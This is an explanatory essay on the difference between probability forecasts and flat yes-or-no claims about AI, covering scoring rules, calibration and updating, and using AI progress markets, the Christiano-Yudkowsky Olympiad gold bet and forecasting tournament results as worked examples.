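# Probability forecasts and yes-or-no claims about AI developments

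## What a probability says that a yes-or-no claim does not

Forecasts about artificial intelligence usually take one of two forms. A yes-or-no claim states that something will or will not happen, for example that machines will match people across most cognitive work by some year. A probability forecast states how likely the event is, from 0 to 100%, and the forecaster revises it as evidence comes in. Weather forecasters developed much of the method for judging these probabilities around the middle of the twentieth century. Statisticians and economists built a theory on that method, and forecasting tournaments now apply the method to politics, technology and AI.

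Suppose two people were asked at the start of 2026 whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would release a model called GPT-6 by 31 December of that year. One answers "it will" and the other answers "70%". Both expect the release, but the second person's answer also shows how much doubt she has, since it implies a 30% chance of no release. A business that is building its plans on GPT-6 can use that figure to decide, for example, whether to keep a second supplier. The first person may have the same doubt or none at all, and his answer doesn't show which.

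### Deciding what counts as a release

Neither answer means much without a written definition of "release". Forecasters call such rules resolution criteria. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?* reproduces the criteria for a market on Polymarket, a site where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a rough probability. The general public had to have access, at least through an open beta or an open rolling waitlist. Neither a closed beta nor a product with a name like GPT-5.5 counted. A model under another name could count if it was recognisably the successor to GPT-5, as GPT-4 was to GPT-3.

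Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st* had an earlier deadline and a looser rule than Polymarket's question. It required OpenAI to announce the model and give commercial access to at least some users. If OpenAI had sold the model only to a few dozen firms, the answer would have been yes under Manifold's rule and no under Polymarket's. Even with identical deadlines, one person could therefore honestly give 70% on one site and 50% on the other.

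Questions can also contain drafting errors. Accrue's *Grok 5 released by...?* reproduces the rules of another such market, about a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Those rules required the release to be "publicly announced by Anthropic", a competitor, presumably because someone had copied the text from a different market. In a discussion of forecasting questions for 2026 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a commenter asked whether an "AI created song" included one that humans composed and an AI sang, or one whose words an AI drafted and people rewrote. His own estimate ranged from 80% to 5%, depending only on the definition.

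A probability for a vague event has very little value, and a yes-or-no claim about a precise event can be much more useful. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Carlini (2024) complains that people with confident opinions keep them vague. They will say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go, because the Go claim can turn out false. To counter this, he wrote about 30 questions on what AI systems will be able to do. Readers give the probability of a yes for half of the questions, and a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer for the rest. Those who leave an email address get a reminder of their answers each January from 2026 to 2030.

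### Where the 70% comes from

The number is the forecaster's degree of belief, given what they know, and it is usually defined by a bet. In the standard account, given in the statistician Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, your probability for an event is the price at which you would regard a small bet on it as fair, whichever side you had to take. If a ticket pays £1 should GPT-6 come out in time, a forecaster at 70% would buy it for less than 70p and sell it for more. Dawid also thinks there is no need to worry about the "true" probability of rain on a given day. The same applies to GPT-6, since nobody can rerun 2026.

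A forecaster can sensibly start with the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. For a product launch, a forecaster might count how many of the company's earlier models arrived by their expected dates. For an event that has never happened, the count gives zero, which is too low. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains an alternative, using the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after *n* failures in *n* tries, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a try and the count starts in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College founded the field, there had been 65 failures by 2021. The rule then gives a chance of 1/67,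 or about 1.5%, for 2022.

The rule gives unreasonable results when applied in 1956: the people at Dartmouth would have had a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report Epoch AI is explaining, therefore took his starting probability from comparison classes: other ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build, earlier inventions that transformed work, and famous conjectures in mathematics. He also varied what counted as one "try", which changed his central estimate for AGI by 2036 almost fourfold. The estimate was 4% when a try was a calendar year, 8% when it was a 1% increase in all the research done so far, and 15% when it was a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to develop an AI system. The method deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems already are, so its estimates are useful starting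 points but poor final forecasts.

### Dates, ranges and conditions

Many AI forecasts are about when something will happen. These require a probability distribution over the possible dates rather than a single percentage. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 10% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. She spreads another 35% over the years from 2031 to 2060, and gives the remaining 10% to its happening after 2060 or never.

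Her modal year, the single year she thinks most likely, is 2028, though she gives it only a 20% chance. Her median date, by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, falls in 2030, because the running total is 45% at the end of 2029 and 55% a year later. Her 90% interval is the range she thinks is 90% likely to contain the true date. If she cuts off 5% at each end, it starts partway through 2027 and runs past 2060, possibly with no upper limit. A journalist would have some basis for writing "expert says 2028", "expert says 2030" or "expert has no idea". The running totals also give her probability that the event will have happened by any given date, such as 30% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2030.

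On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, a user called H559 (2023) opened a question on when OpenAI would announce GPT-5. The community's final forecast was 14 August 2025, and OpenAI announced it on 7 August. Being a week out does not make that forecast a failure, but the sentence "GPT-5 will arrive on 14 August" was false.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if some other stated thing is true. The person who puts the chance of a GPT-6 release by December at 70% might reason that OpenAI has an 80% chance of finishing the main training run by midsummer, and that a release by December is 80% likely if it does and 30% likely if it doesn't. Her overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. Splitting the number up lets somebody else see where they disagree with her. They may accept both conditional forecasts but think that the training run is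 late. Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as claims about causes, though. If a release by OpenAI is more likely given that a competitor releases first, the reason could be competitive pressure, or that both companies got their new chips in the same month.

### Scoring the answer

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to mark forecasts that forecasters could not game. As Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, describes it, a forecaster working under the marking schemes of the day could find it easier to study the scheme than the weather, and might then predict something other than what he expected. His solution, in the form people use now, is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

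Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all her questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. "It will", read as 100%, scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong.

Now consider someone who really believes 70% and is deciding what to say. If she says 70%, she expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims certainty, she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. She does worse by exaggerating, and the same is true of any other number she might pick. If *q* is what she believes and *p* is what she says, her expected score is

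*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The term *q*(1 − *q*) comes from her own uncertainty, and nothing she says can change it. The other term is the cost of saying something that she doesn't believe, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For the person at 70% the options look like this (the last column is for the logarithmic score, a harsher alternative to Brier's):

| What she says | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Brier score she expects | Logarithmic score she expects |
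|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory. Many natural-looking rules are not strictly proper. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, mentions the linear score, which some people still use and under which the forecaster scores whatever probability she gave to the outcome that happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely should claim to be certain of it, because she expects 0.70 points for doing so and only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for reporting 70%.

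Most people keep score of pundits by marking each forecast right or wrong according to which side of 50% it falls on. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that such a rule is proper but not strictly proper. This means that a forecaster who reports her true probability can expect to score as well as, but no better than, if she had reported any other probability on the same side of 50%. "It will", "70%" and "51%" all get the same mark, so the score ignores how confident the forecaster was.

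The other strictly proper rule in wide use is the logarithmic score, −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it does not. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains why the logarithm is a natural choice. If the events are independent, the product of the probabilities that a forecaster gave to each outcome that occurred is the probability she gave to the whole record. Total logarithmic scores rank forecasters in the same order as that product does. If she gave zero probability to something that happened, the product is zero and her total score is infinite, however good the rest of her record.

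Real forecasters do sometimes rule out something that then happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared several agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a slightly better Brier score (0.184) than Trinity College Dublin (0.193). Dublin's logarithmic score was 0.587, but the Korean agency's was infinite because at least once it had given zero probability to what then occurred. Dimitriadis and colleagues also quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it absurd that the logarithmic rule makes calling a very improbable thing impossible "an unforgivable sin". Whether he was right depends on the use. The difference between one in a thousand and zero may be all that matters for a rare catastrophe, but it hardly matters for a chatbot's launch date. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and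 forecast evaluation*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A score combines several aspects of a forecaster's skill, including calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. About 70% of the events that someone gives a 70% chance should happen. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. When the forecaster had given rain less than a 20% chance, it rained 7% of the time, which is consistent with good calibration. When he had given it 80% or more, it rained only half the time. A reader who knew this could have lowered the forecaster's high probabilities of rain before deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecaster's 90% intervals should likewise miss about one time in ten, and they are too wide if they never miss.

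A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. Dawid's example is a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day. In Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions, so someone who had said 30% each time would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. The actual forecaster, who varied his forecasts, did better, scoring 0.095. (Brier's figures are twice these because he added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain.) Likewise, if AI companies met six deadlines in ten, an analyst could answer 60% to every question about a launch and be well calibrated. A customer who asked about GPT-6 in particular would learn nothing from her beyond that average.

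Gneiting and Raftery say the aim is to make forecasts as sharp as possible "subject to calibration". For a yes-or-no event, a forecast is sharper the closer it is to 0 or 100%. Yes-or-no claims are therefore as sharp as possible, but they are calibrated only if the person making them is never wrong. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that average scores are directly comparable only between people who answered the same questions. A Brier score of 0.05 is easy to get when predicting whether well-known companies will still exist next month, while 0.20 might be very good when predicting which research method will win out over the next two years.

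### Changing the number

A probability is also easier to revise than a flat claim, and the arithmetic for doing it is short. Bayes' rule in odds form says

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. Suppose it is midsummer and the forecaster still gives GPT-6 a 70% chance of coming out by December, which is odds of 7 to 3. She thinks that if it is coming by then, there is a 60% chance that developers will spot its name in OpenAI's software documentation by the end of September. If it isn't, she puts the chance at 30%, since companies sometimes write documentation for products that slip. Then someone spots the name. The likelihood ratio is 60/30 = 2, so her odds double to 14 to 3, and her probability rises about twelve points to 14/17, or about 82%. Someone who jumped from 70%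 to 99% on the same news would be claiming that a leak like this almost never comes before a delay.

If September passes and nobody finds anything, that is evidence too. The ratio is then 40/70, so the odds fall to 4 to 3 and her probability should drop to about 57%.

By her own estimates, the chance of a sighting is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 51%. So at midsummer she sees a 51% chance of ending up at 82% and a 49% chance of ending up at 57%. The weighted average of these is 70%, which is her current probability. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who is sure that she will be at 85% by October should say 85% now. She can still reasonably change her forecast a lot in a week. But if her colleagues can regularly guess which way she will move next, she has been leaving out something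 she already knew.

The person who said "it will" has no such procedure for revising his view. Taken literally, his odds are infinite, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio above zero leaves them infinite. The remedy is to give no possible event a probability of zero. Dawid reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule. In practice, someone who made a flat claim does change his mind when the news is bad enough, but nobody, himself included, can say beforehand how bad that is.

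### What one outcome proves

If December ends without a release, that doesn't show her 70% forecast was wrong, because events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. The outcome can still help compare her with another forecaster. If he had said 40%, he gave a 60% chance to no release and she gave it 30%, so the result favours him by two to one. This evidence is as strong as the sighting in the documentation, and it isn't enough to justify dismissing a forecaster.

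A forecaster's track record builds up slowly. If she gives 70% to each of ten independent events and only four happen, that is evidence against her forecasts, because accurate 70% forecasts would do that badly only about one time in twenty. But questions about AI are seldom independent. A chip shortage or a new safety rule could delay ten launches at once, and the ten misses would then be little more evidence against her than one. Extreme probabilities are much easier to discredit. If an event given 99% doesn't happen, either a one-in-a-hundred accident occurred or the number was wrong, and most people will rightly suspect the number.

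This slowness is a real disadvantage of probabilities compared with flat claims. A single failure refutes a claim that something will happen. A commentator who says 70% about everything can take credit for the hits and point to his 30% after the misses, and he will get away with it unless somebody keeps a full record. People who never think in odds also understand a flat claim, remember it and repeat it accurately, which they rarely do with a distribution over dates. Words such as "likely" don't solve these problems, because readers attach very different numbers to them. Some decisions, such as whether to launch a product, require somebody to turn the probability into a yes or a no anyway.

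Meteorologists have mostly been unimpressed by this defence. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy, a leading figure in the study of weather forecasts, who wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty was "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally did the greatest possible damage to a forecast's quality and value. That seems too strong when there is hardly any uncertainty to ignore. Someone who thinks an event is 95% likely but says "it will happen" expects a Brier score of 0.05, compared with 0.0475 for stating 95%. The loss of 0.0025 is small enough to accept for the sake of a plain sentence. For someone who thinks the event is 70% likely, the same shortcut worsens the expected score by 0.09, thirty-six times as much.

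## The bet on an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who worry that advanced AI could be catastrophic, were arguing about how suddenly it would arrive. Christiano expected many small improvements that would transform the economy over several years. Yudkowsky thought AI could go from limited uses to overwhelming power with little economic warning. In the transcripts of their debate, they and Ajeya Cotra looked for bets on which the two views would predict different outcomes.

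Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a disagreement they could bet on. Yudkowsky named some events he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the end of the world, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the one usable disagreement they found, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Researchers had already proposed an "IMO Grand Challenge" to build an AI that could win gold. Metaculus put the chance of that by 2025 at about 8%, and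 Yudkowsky thought it should be at least twice as high.

### The terms

Christiano first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025. Within a week, he had looked up old problems and medal thresholds and roughly doubled his estimate, though nothing about AI had changed. His final forecast was an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before that year's contest. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6.

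Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" originally referred to the Grand Challenge. He then noticed that the challenge required the AI's makers to publish its code before the contest, and restated his forecast as a probability of more than 16% that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. The figures people usually quote are therefore correct, but they refer to slightly different events. "At least 16%" also can't be scored, because someone who thought the probability was 90% could have said it too. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher number and, after emailing him, treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

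Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credit as forecasters, and Christiano worked out the amounts in advance. If an AI got gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit, which would double his weight relative to Christiano's. If no AI did, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome.

The difference in wording later led to a dispute on Manifold, where traders had opened a market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Early in 2025, one trader argued that a new model should count if it could solve the 2024 problems. Others replied that a model trained after the 2024 contest might have seen the answers. Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 Olympiad.

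He also posted detailed criteria on the market's page. The AI had to reach the gold threshold in the time that human contestants get, counting only complete solutions. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer can check. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. If the terms had allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December, he thought he would have said 10% instead of 8%, a change equal to a quarter of the gap between the two men's forecasts.

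### The same event in a forecasting tournament

In 2022 a much larger group forecast the same achievement. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October of that year. It recruited 169 people. By the institute's later count, 89 were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. (An earlier summary reverses the two numbers.)

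*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts again. In the last stage, participants read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts.

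The organisers paid prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that nobody could check for decades, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards a forecaster for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, as forecasters discussed their predictions over the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates for the date of "advanced AI" shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts who answered grew by 35%.

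One question was about the year in which an AI would win gold at the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* confirms the commonly cited figures. Superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% probability, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### July 2025

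No AI had reached a gold-medal score by the start of July 2025, though AlphaProof, a specialised system from Google, had come close in 2024 by solving four of the six problems, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* The best general-purpose language models could solve only two of the six problems on the American equivalent in spring 2025. On Manifold, the price of a yes fell from above 80% earlier in the year to 45% on 12 July, a few days before the exam.

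Google and OpenAI then each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five problems, worth 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. According to OpenAI's statement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, its model worked under exam conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

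OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists mark its proofs, while the contest's own coordinators marked Google's. Mowshowitz (2025) notes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that OpenAI announced its result straight after the closing ceremony and Google waited until the following Monday. Both announcements came soon enough for Christiano to give the companies the benefit of the doubt about whether they had adjusted their systems after the contest. According to a comment under his original post, the Manifold market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". The result also fits Yudkowsky's wording, since the capability existed before the end of 2025.

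The July results did not meet every set of criteria that people had written for an AI gold medal, so a trader who predicted them correctly could still have lost money by not reading a market's rules. Neither company had published its model's code before the contest, so the original Grand Challenge remained unmet. On Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, the user in charge judged that no publicly available model had come anywhere near gold. The Polymarket contract *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* used the Grand Challenge and a separate prize for AI mathematics as its sources, and a yes share sold for a tenth of a cent in its last listed trades. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the committee behind the Grand Challenge and the company that funds the prize to verify the result.

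Christiano's other forecast gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the year's hardest problem. That was problem 6, and neither system solved it.

### Scoring the four forecasts

With the Brier and logarithmic scores, where lower is better, the forecasts of a gold medal compare as follows.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score, given the gold | Brier score if there had been none | Logarithmic score, given the gold |
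|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 3.77 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 | 2.53 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 | 2.45 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 | 1.83 |

All four Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would have got by saying 50%. If the organisers had asked for a yes or a no, all four would presumably have said no and been equally wrong, so the result would have given no reason to prefer one to another.

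Because both forecasters gave probabilities, we can measure how strongly the result favours one over the other. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2. Someone who had been undecided between them, at odds of 1 to 1, should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, which is a 67% probability that his was the better forecast. Someone who had favoured Christiano by 9 to 1 should still favour him by 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Yudkowsky would need to win five independent bets like this one to take the undecided person past 95%.

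Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, and the undecided person would have moved only from 50% to 52%. Before the result, someone halfway between the two men would therefore have expected an 88% chance of learning almost nothing and a 12% chance of a modest update towards Yudkowsky. If Yudkowsky had said 40%, the gold medal would have favoured him by 5 to 1, but the lack of one would have favoured Christiano by about 1.5 to 1, rather than 1.1 to 1.

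Even a ratio of 2 may be too high for judging the two men's broader views, because it compares two numbers that neither man had worked on for long. A reader of Christiano's post objected that he would give the winner only about 1.05 times the weight. A second commenter pointed out that people want to know whose model of AI is right, while the bet mostly compared a few hours' thought by each man. Christiano replied that neither of them had particularly careful views and that it would be reasonable not to update much. Another reader had given a probability of 30% and, when asked why, said it was "just an intuition". He beat both men, which shows that one result can favor a forecast with little reasoning behind it.

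### What the participants learned

Before the outcome was known, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", the sudden change that Yudkowsky expected, would rise from 30% to 50%. These updates correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. He would also have to consider that he had been too confident in general. He added that the update would be somewhat smaller if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

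This is a good but rare practice. Anyone can now check whether his later forecasts moved as he said they should, and he couldn't claim after July that the Olympiad had never mattered. He had also listed what he would not learn from the result. For example, it had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proof.

In his comments on Manifold shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave two reasons why his forecast had been too low. He thought he had overestimated how hard the tasks in his own field were (he had competed at the Olympiad). Yudkowsky had also picked the forecast he disagreed with most, and a forecast that an opponent picks from many is more likely than average to be wrong. But Christiano did not think these errors were the main explanation. He wrote that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th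 percentile of what he had expected. This defence is reasonable, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve, but a badly calibrated forecaster would say the same.

The medal may not have justified even the update that Christiano had planned. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the result was weak evidence of new abilities, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than anything they had managed. It also argues that the systems were lucky, since they would have missed gold if the exam had included one more hard problem. Christiano would then have gained his eighth of a bit. In 2022 he had already said that most of the probability of a gold came from the chance that one of the four years would have an easy set of problems.

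But Epoch AI was comparing the result with what AI could do in early July 2025. Someone whose expectations dated from 2021 also had to account for all the progress that had made those five problems look ordinary by then, and most of that progress was known before the exam. Christiano should therefore have made much of his update by the time the medal was announced.

### The tournament's other questions

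A single bet isn't enough to rank forecasters, but the tournament gives a somewhat larger sample. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields did about equally well. The most accurate group of participants and the least accurate differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain.

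The two groups' forecasts were further apart on AI. Besides the Olympiad question, three questions were about the best score any AI would reach on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The benchmarks were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (school and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes.

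| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The four questions are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this pushed up all four results. Anyone who had learned the MATH score early should have raised their forecasts for the other three. If the questions were independent, one could multiply the ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive. If one result had made the rest certain, only its own ratio would count, and the evidence would be between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The true figure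 lies between these extremes, and finding it would require each group's probability for all four results together.

The questions on climate technology make it even harder to say that the experts were simply better. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts had again expected faster progress than the superforecasters, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. They may have been more optimistic about technology in general, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. There are too few questions to distinguish that from real insight into AI.

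Forecasters had made the same mistake about AI before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. The true result fell in "the far right tail" of their distributions. This earlier miss makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, although the two results partly overlap because both contests included MATH. Forecasters do not always underestimate progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that in a later survey about benchmarks at the end of 2025, the median forecasts were mostly close.

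Superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between the two groups, but the median still did not beat the extended trend.

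The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views about long-run risks to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered, according to Hadshar's figures. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1.

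## Markets on what AI companies will release or announce

Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), which opened on 28 October 2025, lets people bet on whether OpenAI will make that announcement. A yes share pays $1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. In the latest trades on Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket, a yes share cost between 11.5 and 13 cents as of 11 June 2026. People usually read such a price as a probability of 12 or 13%.

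### From a price to a probability

A yes share works like the £1 ticket in Dawid's definition of probability. A trader who thinks an announcement is 20% likely expects to gain 7 cents on every yes share she buys at 13 cents. Another who thinks it is 5% likely expects to gain 7 cents on every no share he buys at 88 cents. Her purchases raise the yes price and his lower it, until neither wants to risk more money. The price settles near a rough average of the traders' beliefs, weighted toward those who bet the most.

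Buyers and sellers get slightly different prices. In early June, someone buying a yes share immediately paid 13 cents, or about 13.5 including what was presumably a fee, while someone selling immediately received about 11.6. Anyone whose estimate lay between 11.6% and 13.5% had no reason to trade right away, so "12%" represents a range about two points wide.

Traders also have to wait for their money. Someone who bought a "no" share for 88 cents on 11 June would get $1 after 31 December if he won. Invested elsewhere at 4% a year, the 88 cents would have grown to about 90 by then. Unless the site pays interest on his stake, the share is worth buying only if he thinks "no" is at least 90% likely. A trader who puts the chance of an announcement at 11% therefore gains nothing by betting against it at 12 cents, and the "yes" price stays a little too high.

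Gamblers' habits also raise the price. BTC-ECHO's *Wann überschreitet Bitcoin wieder die 100.000 US-Dollar?* (2026) discusses a contract on the price of Bitcoin that also cost 12 cents. A win pays about eight times the stake, which attracts people who will overpay for a chance at a rare big payout. Economists call this the longshot bias. BTC-ECHO treats the 10% the site displayed for that contract as closer to an upper limit than to a central estimate.

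The OpenAI price is based on very little trading. By 11 June, 504 traders had exchanged about $78,000 in more than seven months. The 25 latest entries in Struct's list covered six days, and the largest was for $104. In a market this thin, one person with a few thousand dollars can move the price a long way, which may partly explain why it ranged from 10 to 33 cents over 91 days. Trading was even thinner in Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by* (2026), a contract on a later OpenAI model. Its page gave 74% as the traders' collective probability of a release by 31 December when they had traded only one dollar.

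Given the waiting cost and the longshot bias, the June price is best read as roughly one in ten, and perhaps a little less.

A price can also fall without news, because less time remains for the event to happen. Struct showed the OpenAI contract at 16% on 27 April, with 248 days left. If the chance of an announcement were the same every day, the passage of time alone would have lowered the probability to about 13% by 11 June, with 203 days left, and would account for most of the fall.

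### An announcement is a different event from AGI

Under the rule that Struct reproduces, the contract pays if OpenAI or one of its official representatives says by the end of 2026 that the company has built AGI. The rule doesn't define AGI or require anyone to check whether the claim is true. Yes shares would therefore pay if OpenAI made the claim about a system that most researchers think falls short of AGI, but not if it built AGI without saying so or if a competitor built it first.

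The probability of an announcement combines three other probabilities:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose one trader thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI will exist by the end of the year. She expects OpenAI to be cautious about announcing it, so she gives an announcement a 25% chance if AGI exists and 3% if it doesn't. Overall, she puts the chance of an announcement at 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.03, or about 12%. A second trader gives AGI only a 2% chance but thinks OpenAI is prone to exaggeration. He gives an announcement a 50% chance if AGI exists and 11% if it doesn't, which also comes to about 12%. Both traders would therefore consider 12 cents a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if OpenAI announces AGI, even though their estimates of the chance that AGI will exist differ by a factor of twenty.

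Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, has twice said that AGI has been achieved. Neither statement could settle the contract, because Huang sells chips to OpenAI but does not speak for it. He made the first claim in a podcast released on 22 March 2026, according to *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026). The interviewer had defined AGI as a system that could build a technology company worth more than $1 billion, and Huang pointed out that the company didn't have to last. He put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. In September he said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed the claim.

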